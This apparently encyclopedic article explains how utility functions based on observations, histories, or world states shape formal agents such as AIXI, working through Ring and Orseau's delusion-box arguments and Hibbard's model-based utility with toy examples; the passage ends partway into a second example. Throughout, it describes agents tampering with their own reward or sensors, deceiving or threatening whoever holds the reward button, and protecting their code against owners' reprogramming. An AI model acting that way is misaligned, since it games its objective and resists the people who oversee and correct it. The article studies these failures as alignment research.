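# Observation-Based and World-Directed Utility Functions in Formal Agent Models

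## What can an agent's utility function be about?

A utility function assigns a number, called a utility, to each possible outcome. In decision theory, and in the part of artificial intelligence that borrows from it, a rational agent picks the action with the highest expected utility. The utility could depend only on what the agent's sensors receive, such as a reward signal or a camera image, or it could depend on the state of the world, whether or not any sensor registers it. Formal models of agents exist in both designs. Since about 2011, researchers have argued that the choice between them affects whether a capable agent does the job its builders intended or only makes its sensors indicate that the job is done.

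### The loop between agent and environment

Most of this work shares one mathematical framework, which Hibbard (2012) sets out compactly in *Model-based Utility Functions*. At each discrete time step, the agent sends an action to its environment and gets back an observation, which is everything the agent receives in that step. Hutter (2012) gives the example of a camera image with a numerical reward in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*. The agent's history is the sequence of actions and observations so far.

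The agent does not know which environment it is in. Its hypotheses are environment programs, which take the agent's actions as input and print observations as output. One program might describe a room with a window, another the same room with a photograph of a window. Before observing anything, the agent gives each program a weight, and these weights form its prior. It then eliminates every program that would have printed something other than what it observed, and the remaining programs keep their relative weights. The agent's probability for a given next observation is the total weight of the remaining programs that print it, divided by the total weight of all remaining programs. This also covers random environments, because each amounts to a weighted collection of deterministic ones.

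Choice works by looking ahead. Write h for a history, ha for that history followed by action a, and hao for the same with observation o added. Then

value(h) = w · u(h) + the highest value(ha) among the available actions

value(ha) = the sum, over every possible observation o, of P(o | ha) · value(hao)

Here u is the utility function, w is a weight that depends on how far ahead the step lies, and P is the prediction just described. The agent alternates between maximizing over its own actions and averaging over the environment's replies, as far ahead as w is nonzero. Ring and Orseau (2011) note in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* that the utility function, the weights w, the prior and the sets of possible actions and observations fully describe such an agent. Changing only the utility function produces an agent with the same starting beliefs but different aims.

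The best-known agent of this kind is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000). AIXI considers every computable environment and, following Occam's razor, favors those with shorter programs. It gives a program q the initial weight 2^(−ℓ(q)), where ℓ(q) is the program's length in bits, so each extra bit halves the weight. AIXI maximizes the expected sum of its rewards. No computer can run it exactly, though Hutter describes an approximation that learned Pacman and a simple form of poker without knowing the rules.

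No agent earns more reward than AIXI on average over all computable environments, weighted by the prior, but other agents can beat it in particular environments (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026, *From AGI to ASI*). A badly chosen universal prior can even keep AIXI from ever learning to act optimally in the environment it faces. As Meulemans and colleagues (2025) recount in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, this refuted a conjecture that AIXI would eventually act optimally in any computable environment. AIXI's hypotheses also don't include AIXI itself, because they are all computable programs and AIXI is not computable. It is still a useful test case, because if it does something its designer would hate, a shortage of computing power can't be the cause.

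### A robot looking for gold

A hypothetical robot uses a camera to prospect for gold. Gold in front of the lens makes the image yellow. The robot can try to get a yellow image by digging, which may turn up gold, or it can paint its own lens yellow.

Some of the yellow metal in the ground is gold, and some is a look-alike, a different substance that produces the same observations as gold whatever the robot does with it. In the terms above, the image is the observation, the commands to dig or paint are actions, and the metal's composition is a hidden state, a part of the environment that the agent does not observe directly and must infer.

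### Four possible inputs

The narrowest input a utility function can take is a reward inside the observation. Ring and Orseau define a reinforcement-learning agent, one that learns from rewards, by splitting each observation into a reward between 0 and 1 and everything else, and setting the utility at each step to the latest reward. The agent uses the rest of the observation only as evidence about future rewards. If a small program in the robot's chassis issues a reward whenever the image is yellow, the robot works to raise that number. Heinisch, in *universal agents and utility functions*, compares AIXI's rewards to bars on a screen, which the agent tries to push as high as possible without connecting them to any pattern in the world.

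Rewards are attractive because nobody has to write down in advance what a good outcome looks like. A person with a button can judge outcomes as they come up. Hutter imagines a humanoid robot run by AIXI whose reward combines its battery level and bodily condition with praise and punishment from teachers. The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed, more broadly, that everything we mean by goals comes down to maximizing the expected total of a received signal. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) cites this "reward hypothesis" and observes that results supporting it typically rest on simplifying assumptions that fail for agents as general as AIXI. Heinisch worries about how an agent might obtain its reward. If Bob pushes the reward button, a clever enough agent can get the same reward by serving Bob's goals, threatening him, deceiving him,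 or having someone else take over the button.

A utility function can instead take in the observations as a whole. Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent gets utility 1 at the moment its observations pass a fixed test, and 0 otherwise. It needs no reward channel, and the test can be as elaborate as the designer likes, such as requiring an image that stays yellow while the camera turns. But the function doesn't take the agent's actions as input, so digging and painting get the same utility if they lead to the same images. This design and the reward-based one both count as observation-based utility, because a reward is part of an observation.

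Adding the actions gives history-based utility, which Heinisch proposed as the replacement for rewards. It can express any reward-based goal, because a designer can define the utility as the sum of the rewards in the history. The designer can now also attach a penalty to the paint command. Mennen (2012), in *A utility-maximizing varient of AIXI*, grants that this is a little better but doubts that it is enough, because an agent will exploit any flaw in the ban. A robot forbidden to use the paint, for example, can still park in front of a yellow wall. History-based utility also can't distinguish gold from the look-alike, because digging up either one produces exactly the same history, and a function can't give two outputs for one input.

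History-based utility functions still form a very large class. Wyeth and Hutter extend AIXI to any continuous utility function on histories, including histories that end early because the agent dies. They do this partly because a designer may want users to be able to specify the goal, and partly because of the argument that a reward maximizer would seek power whatever rewards its creators gave it. A utility function is continuous, roughly, if a long enough opening stretch of the history determines the utility as closely as one likes. Without some such condition, there may be no best plan. For example, if an agent gets utility 1 − 1/t for first pressing a button at step t and 0 for never pressing it, any plan to press the button can be improved by waiting one more step.

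The remaining option is world-directed utility, whose input is the state or course of the world, observed or not. Mennen gets there with a small change to AIXI. Everything that happens depends on the program the world runs on and on the agent's actions, so those two should be the inputs. For each possible future, AIXI adds up, over all the programs q that would produce it,

(rₖ + … + rₘ) · 2^(−ℓ(q))

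where rₖ to rₘ are the rewards from now until the end of the agent's life. Mennen's agent adds up

U(q, a₁ … aₘ) · 2^(−ℓ(q))

where a₁ to aₘ are all its actions. In AIXI's sum the rewards are the same for every q, since all these programs print the same observations. In Mennen's sum the utility can differ from one program to the next. A program with gold under the camera can count for 1 and a program with the look-alike for 0, even though every image matches. This asks a lot of U, which has to locate the gold inside an arbitrary computer program.

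Other papers express the same idea with explicit states. In *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners* (Everitt and Hutter, 2018), the world passes through a sequence of hidden states, which a utility function can take as input. Each state depends on the previous state and the agent's action, and gives rise to an observation. In the earlier *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016), the agent still receives a reward, but it is uncertain which function of states is the right utility function and uses the reward only as possibly corrupted evidence about this. Hibbard's model-based utility uses the states of a model that the agent has learned. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2014) calls this second best, because utility would ideally depend directly on the state of the environment, and errors in the model will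 carry over into the utility.

### Evidence and objective

A commenter on Heinisch's post objected by asking how a machine can tell real utility from apparent utility when its only information is sensory data.

An agent's evidence and its goal are separate parts of its design. A world-directed robot sees the same images as the other robots, uses them to weigh environment programs, and averages its utility over those programs. It can be wrong about the gold and may never find out. People also care about things they aren't observing. Hibbard describes his dogs, who are out of sight as he writes but who he believes are resting in the kitchen. He cares whether they are happy, and he judges that they are, using a mental model built from past observations. Kosoy's *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* gives the example of Alice in Dominica, who donates to the Against Malaria Foundation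 to save a life in Africa that she will probably never see.

No experiment, however, can distinguish gold from a perfect look-alike. If two programs print the same observations whatever the agent does, the evidence rules out both or neither, and their relative weight stays where the prior set it. Kosoy gives a simple case in which an agent whose rewards depend on such a difference cannot learn to act well, even though none of its mistakes is irreversible. Her remedy is to attach rewards only to states that differ in some observable consequence. Her robot that sorts gold and silver balls by weight is in a better position. It can see every ball and bin but does not know which metal is heavier, so it cannot see its reward directly, but it can find out by weighing a ball. Similarly, an assay would expose an ordinary look-alike, such as a yellow mineral. It is fair to ask whether a designer should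 want an agent to care about the difference between gold and a perfect look-alike, which will never show up in any observation.

### Why a designer would care

Suppose one robot has an observation-based utility function that values seeing yellow, while another has a world-directed utility function that values gold and treats yellow as a sign of it. Ordinarily, nobody could tell them apart, since both dig where yellow metal is likely. But a pot of yellow paint would let either robot see more yellow without obtaining any gold, which would satisfy only the first. Ring and Orseau's delusion box, an imagined device that lets an agent rewrite its observations before it receives them, generalizes the paint example.

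Most designers want an agent to obtain actual gold, not just a yellow picture. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes the intended reward, which would encourage the task the designer has in mind, from the observed reward, which the agent receives. In the paper's running example, an agent pushes rocks and diamonds around a grid, and should earn a point for each diamond in a goal area and lose one for each rock. The program that awards the points relies on information about what is in the goal area, so an agent that can influence this information can collect points without moving any diamonds.

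Everitt and Hutter measure this gap. They start from the designer's utility over sequences of world states and convert it into a utility over histories by averaging over the states that could underlie each history. Misalignment is the expected difference between this utility and the agent's own, given how the agent actually behaves. While the robot digs in ground that has not been tampered with, yellow and gold nearly always go together, so the measured misalignment is small. It grows once the robot picks up the brush, even though the robot's utility function has not changed.

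Whether a robot that values yellow would reach for the paint depends on what it expects to gain, and nothing here has yet proved that it would. The robot that values gold raises harder questions. Its designer has to define its utility on a model that the robot has not yet learned, and the finished model may contain nothing that matches the designer's description of gold. The averaging that Everitt and Hutter use suggests that a utility over worlds might really be a utility over histories, which would make the two designs more similar than they look. It is also unclear whether valuing gold protects the robot from fooling itself, and whether "gold" in its model refers to the metal or only to another part of the model. A robot that acquires its aims through training on rewards might come to value the reward, the yellow, the gold, or something its designer never thought of.

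## Why would an agent that values its observations tamper with its own sensors?

A robot that values seeing yellow will paint its lens if it expects more yellow from the paint than from digging. In 2011 Ring and Orseau made this comparison for four kinds of agent and concluded that three of them would interfere with their own inputs. According to the online forum LessWrong, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on the risks of AI, had already argued that AIXI would find ways to control its own reward channel. Ring and Orseau added a formal model with explicit assumptions.

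### The delusion box

The model splits the world in two. The inner environment contains everything the agent was built to deal with, such as the ground and the gold. It prints an observation at each step, but that observation does not go straight to the agent. It passes through the delusion box, which applies a function d from observations to observations:

o = d(oᵉ)

Here oᵉ is what the inner environment printed and o is what the agent receives.

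The agent supplies d. Each of its actions has two parts: a program for the box to run at that step and an ordinary action that passes to the inner environment. In one step, the robot can send the command to dig along with a program that turns every pixel yellow. At first the box runs the identity function, which leaves observations unchanged. The inner environment has no access to the box's program, so nothing in it can react to the tampering.

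The box and the inner environment together form one environment program, which is a hypothesis in the agent's prior like any other. Nothing marks the box as off limits, and the agent does not know at the start that its actions have two parts. Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has explored enough for P(DB), the probability it assigns to the box's existence, to be as high as their arguments need.

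They intend the box to represent anything that gives an agent control over its own input, such as a way to reprogram the hardware that issues its rewards. They think a capable agent in the real world will probably find such a thing, because it will have a great deal of control over its immediate surroundings, including its sensors.

### An agent that values reward

The reinforcement-learning agent's utility is its latest reward. It weights every step equally up to a fixed horizon and ignores later ones. Its best program for the box therefore replaces every reward with 1, the maximum.

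Whether it will run this program depends on P(DB) and on r, the average reward per step that it would get if the box exists and it leaves the box alone. Suppose first that it tries the box. If the box exists, it gets 1 per step, and if not, it can't get less than 0. Trying the box is therefore worth at least

P(DB) · 1

Now suppose that it doesn't try. It gets r on average if the box exists, and at most 1 if there is no box. Abstaining is therefore worth at most

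P(DB) · r + (1 − P(DB)) · 1 = 1 − P(DB) · (1 − r)

The agent is sure to use the box once the first quantity exceeds the second. Collecting the P(DB) terms gives P(DB) · (2 − r) > 1, or

P(DB) > 1/(2 − r)

A robot that averages 0.6 from digging will switch to the box by the time it is about 71% sure that the box exists. One that averages 0.9 will switch by about 91%.

These figures are upper limits, and the real switching point could be far lower. The derivation assumes that if there is no box, the robot gets no reward for trying it and full reward for abstaining. Suppose instead that a program sent to a nonexistent box does nothing, and the robot receives reward r from digging in the meantime. Trying the box is then worth P(DB) + (1 − P(DB)) · r, which is more than r for any P(DB) above zero, so even a one-in-a-thousand suspicion that the box exists would be enough. Increasing the reward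 for digging shrinks the gain from tampering, but doesn't remove it unless the robot gets the maximum reward at every step.

This argument depends very little on how the agent forms its beliefs. Hibbard points out that it works for any prior, and that it still works if the agent replaces its weighted collection of programs with the single most probable one. A better model of the world doesn't protect the agent, because it makes the box easier to find. Ring and Orseau note that the agent would tamper even if it were a Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite will increase its utility. If the utility is the reward, requiring a proof doesn't prevent tampering, because tampering does increase the reward.

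*AIXIJS* (Aslanides, 2016) includes a small demonstration with an approximate version of such an agent. The agent explores a maze, looking for a dispenser that gives a reward of 100. One square of the maze alters the agent's sensors so that every later observation carries a reward of about 10¹⁶, roughly the largest whole number that the programming language handles safely. The agent plans six steps ahead, so it searches for the dispenser until that square is within six steps, then goes straight to the square. Afterwards it has no preference among its actions because they all yield the same reward. Aslanides put the square there to make the point, so this is more an illustration than a test. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) suggests something closer to a test, a simulated world with physics rich enough that an agent could learn to distort the light around it, without anyone having built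 in a ready-made way to tamper.

### The comparison with rats

Researchers call this kind of behavior wireheading, after experiments on rats. According to a National Academy of Sciences biographical memoir of the psychologist James Olds (2024), Olds put a rat with an electrode in its brain into an open field and pressed a hand-held button to give it quarter-second bursts of current. The rat kept going back to the spot where it had received the last burst. *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area* (Olds and Milner, 1954) reports the experiments that followed, in which rats used a lever to stimulate themselves. Rats with unlimited access to the lever may press it for 24 hours or more until they collapse from exhaustion, according to *The Convergence Model of Brain Reward Circuitry*.

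The best-known claim is that rats will starve while pressing a lever to stimulate their brains. *Feasibility and Safety of Continuous and Chronic Bilateral Deep Brain Stimulation* disputes the lesson usually drawn from this. Its rats received stimulation for up to six weeks, lost some weight at first, and then gained it back. But the experimenters kept the current on continuously, so these rats never had to choose between the lever and their food. The result is good evidence that the current does not destroy a rat's appetite, but weaker evidence about what a rat does when it has to give up a meal to get the current.

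Hibbard's *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* (2013) calls the delusion box a precise analogy to the rat experiment for reinforcement-learning agents, because in both cases an action raises the reward directly. The other agents have no reward signal, so applying the term "wireheading" to them is an extrapolation, though Hibbard considers it a natural one. Current usage is similar. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) reserves the term for interference with how rewards are computed or observed. This excludes one of Ring and Orseau's examples, a robot that is rewarded for moving forward without hitting anything and learns to drive in circles, because its sensors work correctly and the fault lies in what its designer chose to reward.

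Ring and Orseau prefer to compare this tampering to drug use. They note that, unlike a drug user, the reinforcement-learning agent can overwrite its reward and leave the rest of the observation alone, so it still sees the world accurately and reasons as well as before.

### Agents that value a goal or a correct prediction

The goal-seeking agent can earn its utility of 1, for observations that pass a fixed test, only once. It is also impatient, and the weight it gives to success halves with each step of delay. Say that the shortest series of observations that passes the test takes s steps, and that the agent needs n steps to pass it without the box. With the box, it can feed itself the right observations in s steps, so trying is worth at least P(DB) · 2^(−s). Abstaining is worth at most 2^(−n). The agent will therefore use the box by the time that

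P(DB) > 2^(s − n)

Suppose the test is three yellow images in a row. If finding gold would take ten steps, the threshold is 2^(−7), or 1 in 128. If it would take four steps, the threshold is one half. If the real route is as quick as the fake one, the threshold is 1, which no probability can exceed.

The gap between the 1 in 128 and the 71% above doesn't show that goal-seekers are much more easily tempted, because the two derivations make different assumptions. The reinforcement-learning derivation allowed for the chance that a world without a box is a very generous one, while this derivation assumes that the goal takes n steps in either case. With the same allowance, so that the agent might reach its goal in s steps if there is no box, the threshold becomes 1/(2 − 2^(s − n)), which is about 50% in the example. The 1 in 128 also depends on steep discounting. If each step of delay reduced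 the value by only 1%, the original threshold would rise to about 93%.

The prediction-seeking agent gets utility 1 whenever it correctly predicts its next observation. Each wrong prediction rules out at least half of the remaining weight of environment programs, so the agent makes about k mistakes while learning an environment whose prior weight is 2^(−k). Suppose the true environment has weight 2^(−1000), while all the environments that contain a delusion box have a combined weight of 2^(−20). The agent would make about 1,000 mistakes learning exactly how the world works, but only about 20 learning that it contains a box. Once more than half the remaining weight is on worlds with a box, the agent programs the box to print something simple, such as an endless series of blank images, and predicts blanks from then on.

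Unlike the reinforcement-learning agent, both of these agents have to replace what they see. As a result, the robot that predicts blanks can no longer tell whether it is standing in a field or on a railway line.

### Why the knowledge-seeking agent behaves differently

The knowledge-seeking agent's utility is u(h) = −ρ(h), where ρ(h) is the total prior weight of the environment programs that fit the history h. The agent therefore wants observations that rule out as many of these programs as possible. It cares only about how much it will know at a single step, a fixed number of steps ahead, so it will accept uninformative observations now if they lead to informative ones later.

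Such an agent can't surprise itself with a program it wrote. If it programs the box to print blanks, it sees blanks in every world that has a box, so the blanks rule out none of those worlds. However long it continues, ρ(h) cannot fall below those worlds' combined weight. The inner environment can bring ρ(h) much lower, towards the weight of the one true program, because its output differs between candidate worlds. Ring and Orseau conclude that the agent may use the box occasionally but will not use it consistently. Their argument applies only to an idealized agent that already knows the true environment when it plans, though they expect a learning agent to behave similarly.

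The knowledge-seeking agent's utility depends entirely on its history, yet it doesn't tamper with its sensors. An agent that values something computed from its inputs therefore doesn't always gain by tampering. It must also be able to write a program that produces high-scoring observations, which is easy if it values rewards, goals or correct predictions, but hard if it values new information.

The protection disappears if the box can produce randomness. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard makes the argument only for box programs that cannot generate all observations with equal probability. A box that tossed coins would produce an endless series of improbable observations, which this utility function rewards. The same problem can occur without a delusion box. Aslanides put a source of random observations next to the starting square of a maze and tested two agents that, like Ring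 and Orseau's, seek improbable observations. Both stayed to watch the noise and stopped exploring. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) also finds that noise distracts such an agent in random environments.

Orseau et al., in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, fix this attraction to noise by redefining knowledge as a reduction in the agent's uncertainty about which environment it is in. Static on a television screen is hard to predict, but it carries no information about the world, so it has no value to this agent. In Aslanides's maze, the revised agent ignored the noise and explored normally. In another test, it visited nearly 99% of the reachable squares within 200 steps on average, compared with 87% and 73% for the two agents that seek improbable observations.

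Ring and Orseau suggest that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence. Orseau, in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, also recommends such an agent because it needs no teacher to give it rewards. But most people who build a machine want it to do something other than learn. A knowledge-seeking robot might dig to find out what the metal is, and would then have no further use for it. It would also have reasons to do things its owners would hate. Hibbard objects that its utility function is too specialized to be a general remedy, and that the agent is still prone to pursuing its end by unintended means, which in his account include spying on people and taking their resources. His objection fits the function, which contains no term for anything people want. Adding one would bring back a quantity that the box might be able to fake.

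### When the agent's code can change

So far, tampering has carried no risk for the agent. *Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents* (Orseau and Ring, 2011), the companion to the delusion paper, let the environment read the agent's code. In the second half of the delusion paper, the environment can also rewrite that code. The code is now stored in the inner environment, and an infinitely fast computer outside the world runs whatever code is there. Each action includes a proposed next version of the code, and each observation includes the version that the environment returns. The agent in effect dies if the returned version no longer pursues the agent's utility.

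Ring and Orseau compare the reinforcement-learning agent with a survival agent, which they define as getting utility 1 at every step on which its original code is intact and 0 otherwise. They use a simplified case in which the code can take only two forms, the original or a "simpleton" that always sends the same action and makes the box print 0. The box can also change the reward while passing on everything that the inner environment printed, so the agent can tamper without losing information.

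While the original code is running, the best policy is to keep the box set to a reward of 1. If the simpleton takes over, the reward is 0. The agent therefore gets a reward of 1 exactly when its code is intact, which matches the survival agent's utility function. Since the two agents also look equally far ahead, they make the same choices. This result holds for agents that know the true environment, and Ring and Orseau think it is reasonable to expect the same of learning agents in the limit.

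This means that the prospecting robot's calculation no longer includes gold. The robot might still dig, but only if digging helps protect its code, for instance by keeping its owners from reprogramming it. Unlike the starving rat, an agent that plans far enough ahead would look after its power supply, because it would collect no reward after losing power.

The result depends heavily on what the simpleton does. In a related thought experiment, LessWrong's *Simpleton Gambit*, an agent is offered an extremely high reward for giving up the ability to do anything but one default action. A utility maximizer accepts. Similarly, if the simpleton left the box printing 1 instead of 0, the reinforcement-learning agent would get full reward with or without its original code, so it would have no reason to defend that code. It wants to survive only to keep the box running. For the prediction-seeking agent,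 Ring and Orseau choose a different simpleton, which passes on the inner environment's real output. That output is hard to predict, so this agent also has a reason to keep its code.

The prediction-seeking agent is in a worse position, however, because it has to blind itself to get its utility and then can't see threats coming. The goal-seeking agent faces a similar conflict. It might first make itself safe, which Ring and Orseau say it could do by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating, and then use the box. Or it might pursue the goal in the inner environment, unless that is more dangerous. The knowledge-seeking agent also protects its code, because it must be intelligent to learn anything, but survival alone doesn't satisfy it.

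Ring and Orseau imagine an environment that deletes an agent's code for one step whenever the agent takes a certain action. After enough experience of this, an agent that values only its survival never takes that action again, so it won't find out if the environment later stops deleting its code.

### What the agent has to believe first

Ring and Orseau call their results "statements" supported by "arguments", and Hibbard agrees that these are not complete proofs, although they look formal. Later papers can be less careful. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* cites Ring and Orseau for AIXI's "eventual degeneration into reward hijacking", as if this were bound to happen. The algebra in the reinforcement-learning argument is too simple to be in doubt, but it is an open question whether P(DB) ever gets high enough.

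While the box runs the identity function, a world with the box produces the same observations as the same world without it. The world without the box is a shorter program, so AIXI's prior favors it. The agent has to try the box to learn about it, and agents of this kind don't always explore. In one of Aslanides's experiments, the agent starts out believing that the squares next to it are probably traps, where it would lose 5 points per step forever. It loses only 1 point per step by waiting, so it stays in its corner for the whole run, even though the maze has no traps. A similar belief that touching its own sensors is probably harmful would keep a reinforcement-learning agent away from the box indefinitely.

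It would be unwise to rely on an agent's preference for simpler hypotheses to keep it from predicting that tampering works. The delusion box is an extra part added to an otherwise complete world, whereas a real camera obeys the same optics as everything else. A robot that has learned how paint changes the look of a wall can work out what paint would do to a lens. The hypothesis that tampering works is simpler in this case, because a world with ordinary paint but a lens that paint can't cover would take a longer program to describe.

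A better reason for doubt is that using the box carries no penalty. It also never fails, and no one in the inner environment can detect its program. Suppose instead that using it carries a penalty of c per step, from effort or the risk of punishment. The threshold becomes 1/(2 − r − c). For a robot that averages 0.9 from digging, a penalty of 0.1 raises the threshold to 1, and the argument no longer shows that the robot will tamper. Designers could try to keep the penalty high, but the robot would then have a reason to look for tampering methods that carry a smaller one.

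All these arguments also assume that the box can alter whatever the utility function takes as input. If a robot's utility depends on gold in the inner environment, a yellow image has no value in itself, and the lower bound of P(DB) · 1 on the value of tampering no longer follows. Hibbard used this gap in his reply, which proposes a utility function computed from a learned model. The reinforcement-learning agent maximizes reward by definition, but whether a system that people train with rewards would aim to maximize them is a separate question.

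## How does a utility function defined on a learned model work?

In 2012 Hibbard proposed that an agent compute its utility in two steps. The agent first infers a model of its environment from everything it has done and observed. It then estimates what state the modeled world is in and assigns a utility to that state. The agent uses its observations only as evidence about that state.

He took the idea from his own motives. Because he cares about his dogs, he has a reason to avoid delusions about them. He can still watch a film on television, which also gives him false observations, because the film updates his model of a make-believe world and not his model of the real one.

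### Inferring the model

AIXI keeps every program that fits its history. Hibbard's agent keeps only the most probable one, and its programs may make random choices as they run. He has two standard kinds in mind. A Markov decision process is a set of states, with probabilities for moving between them after each action. A dynamic Bayesian network splits the state into variables and gives each variable a rule for its next value. The model for a history h is

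λ(h) = the program q with the highest P(h | q) · ρ(q)

Here ρ(q) is the program's prior weight, 2^(−ℓ(q)) as in AIXI, and P(h | q) is the probability that q would print the observations in h if it received the actions in h. For example, suppose q ignores the agent's actions and at each step prints 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2. If the agent has observed 1, 0, 1, then P(h | q) is 0.8 · 0.2 · 0.8 = 0.128. By Bayes' theorem, the product P(h | q) · ρ(q) is proportional to the probability of q given the history. Each extra bit of length halves ρ(q), so a program that is k bits longer than another is more probable only if its P(h | q) is more than 2^k times as large.

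A single best program is a more modest target than AIXI's uncomputable weighted collection, but Hibbard wrote in his first paper on the subject that nobody knew an algorithm for finding it. He gives one in *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors*. Some program lists the observations in order, like a lookup table, so it fits the history perfectly. If that program has n bits, no longer program can beat it, because a longer program has a lower prior and its fit cannot exceed 1. The agent therefore only needs to check the finite number of programs with n bits or fewer. This would take impractically long for any history of interesting length, so a real agent would have to approximate.

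Keeping only one program also discards information about the alternatives. Suppose a model with gold at a certain spot has a probability of 51%, and a model with an ordinary look-alike there has 49%. Mennen's agent, which averages utility over programs, would treat the two possibilities as about equally likely. Hibbard's agent plans as if the gold were certain. It also sees no value in an assay, because the only model it uses already predicts the result.

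### Scoring the model's states

Call the chosen program q₀. As it runs, it passes through a sequence of internal states, written z. The agent doesn't observe z, and usually many different sequences are compatible with the same history. The utility of a history is an average over them:

u(h) = the sum, over every state history z, of P(z | h, q₀) · u_q₀(h, z)

The function u_q₀(h, z) expresses the designer's goal. It assigns a value to each combination of h, the agent's history of actions and observations, and z, the sequence of states the model passes through. P(z | h, q₀) is the probability of those states given the history and the model q₀. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* derives it from Bayes' theorem by multiplying the probability that the model passes through z, given the agent's actions, by the probability that it produces the agent's observations when it does, then rescaling the results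 to add up to 1.

Suppose that one site in ten has gold, and that a clean lens shows yellow at 90% of the sites with gold and 10% of those without. The utility is 1 if the site has gold and 0 if not. When the robot sees yellow through a clean lens, the site is as likely to have gold (0.1 · 0.9) as not (0.9 · 0.1), so the utility of that history is 0.5. If the robot has painted the lens, it sees yellow whether or not there is gold. The image is then no evidence of gold, so the utility stays at 0.1.

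The two histories contain the same image and differ only in the command to paint. Hibbard therefore insists that the utility function take actions as input as well as observations, because without the actions the agent could not account for having covered its own lens. For the same reason, he sees no conflict with Ring and Orseau, whose self-deluding agents compute utility from observations alone.

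Kaelbling (1998) had already described this averaging over hidden states for an agent that is given a correct model in advance. The agent's reward for a set of beliefs is its reward in each possible state, weighted by the probability it gives that state. Kaelbling explains that this average equals the agent's true expected reward, even though the agent seems to be rewarded for merely believing that it is in a good state, because it calculates its beliefs from the correct model. Hibbard's agent has to learn its model, so this guarantee holds only if it learns well.

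### From a training utility to a mature one

A new agent has no model, so it cannot evaluate a utility function of this kind. Hibbard therefore gives the agent a training utility u_T, which makes it explore until some time step M, when it switches to its mature utility, the average above. A designer who knows similar environments might fix M in advance, or the agent might set M itself once its predictions are accurate enough. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* suggests that the knowledge-seeking agent's utility, −ρ(h), could serve as u_T. By step M the agent must also have matched its designer's description of the goal to some part of the model.

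In many real settings, Hibbard would have the agent keep learning after M, for instance by alternating between the two utility functions. This matters because an agent that uses a single model sees no value in experiments that might prove that model wrong, so the motive for running them has to come from the training utility.

Training also removes the doubt about whether an agent would ever discover the delusion box. An agent that is trying to learn what its actions do will try the box along with everything else, so by step M the agents know exactly how to fake their observations. Hibbard uses two examples to examine whether they would keep doing it.

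### The first example: guessing a hidden switch

The first world consists of three switches, s, r and v, each either true or false. At every step they change as follows:

s becomes (r xor v) with probability 0.99, and the opposite with probability 0.01

r becomes the previous s

v becomes the previous r

Xor is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. Unless the 1-in-100 flip happens, the switches repeat a seven-step cycle, shown here with 1 for true and 0 for false.

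| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| r | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| v | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

There is one other possibility, in which all three switches are false and stay false until a flip restarts the cycle.

The agent has two sensors, o and p, which normally show s and v. It never sees r. Its action has four parts, a, b, c and d, where a is a guess. If the agent sets b to true, the sensors show c and d instead of s and v. Because the agent picks c and d, this amounts to a delusion box. The agent's actions don't affect the switches themselves. The mature utility is 1 when the guess a equals "the environment variable that is not observed" and 0 otherwise.

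To pursue this goal, the agent has to work out that r exists. Two sensors can show only four combinations, so they can't track a cycle of seven by themselves. And when the agent overwrites its sensors for a few steps and then stops, the cycle usually resumes in the right place, so the count must be stored somewhere the agent can't overwrite. Hibbard wrote a short program that tried 1,458 combinations of simple rules and starting values. Only the rules above, without the flips, reproduced the cycle. He presents this as an argument, not a proof, that the agent will learn the right model. For example, most of the flips during training might by chance happen when the guess was true, and the agent might conclude that its guesses cause them.

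If the agent learns the right model, the averaging formula simplifies to the probability that the agent's guess about r is correct, where r is the variable in the agent's model, not the switch itself. The best guess is therefore the more probable value of r. Its utility is 1 if the agent is certain about r and 0.5 if it considers true and false equally likely.

When its sensors work, the agent is certain of r, because the value of r at each step is the previous value of s, which the agent has just seen. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* says that the watching agent is right in 99% of steps, but under these rules it is right in every step, because it sees the result of any random flip in s before it has to guess.

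Suppose now that the agent overwrites its sensors and keeps doing so. It can still calculate forward from the last state it saw, but it no longer sees the flips. A flip reverses any later guess that depends on it, and a second one reverses the guess back, so a guess is right when an even number of the relevant flips have occurred. Let m be the number of chances for such a flip. Score each chance as −1 if the flip happens and +1 if it doesn't. The average score is 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98. Multiply the m scores together, and the product is +1 if the guess is right and −1 if it is wrong. The flips are independent, so the average of this product is 0.98^m, which must equal the probability of being right minus the probability of being wrong. Those two probabilities add up to 1, which gives

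P(right) = (1 + 0.98^m) / 2

This is 0.99 for m = 1, about 0.91 for m = 10 and about 0.68 for m = 50. Around four chances in every seven steps affect the guess, so the agent's accuracy falls to 0.91 after about 18 steps without its sensors and to 0.68 after about 88. In the long run, its guesses are no better than coin tosses.

If the agent overwrites its sensors for a single step, the probability that its next guess is right falls only from 1 to 0.99, and after one more observation it is certain again. But the agent gains nothing by overwriting them, because c and d appear nowhere in its utility function. Hibbard concludes that it will never choose the delusion box.

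### The second example: predicting a visible switch

In the first example, the utility depends on something the agent never sees, but the second example shows that this isn't essential. Here the agent has one sensor, o, which shows a switch, s. Two more switches count from one to four. A fair coin toss sets s once per round, and s then keeps its value for four steps. The utility is 1 whenever the agent's guess at one step matches s at the next. The agent can again replace what o shows with a value of its own.

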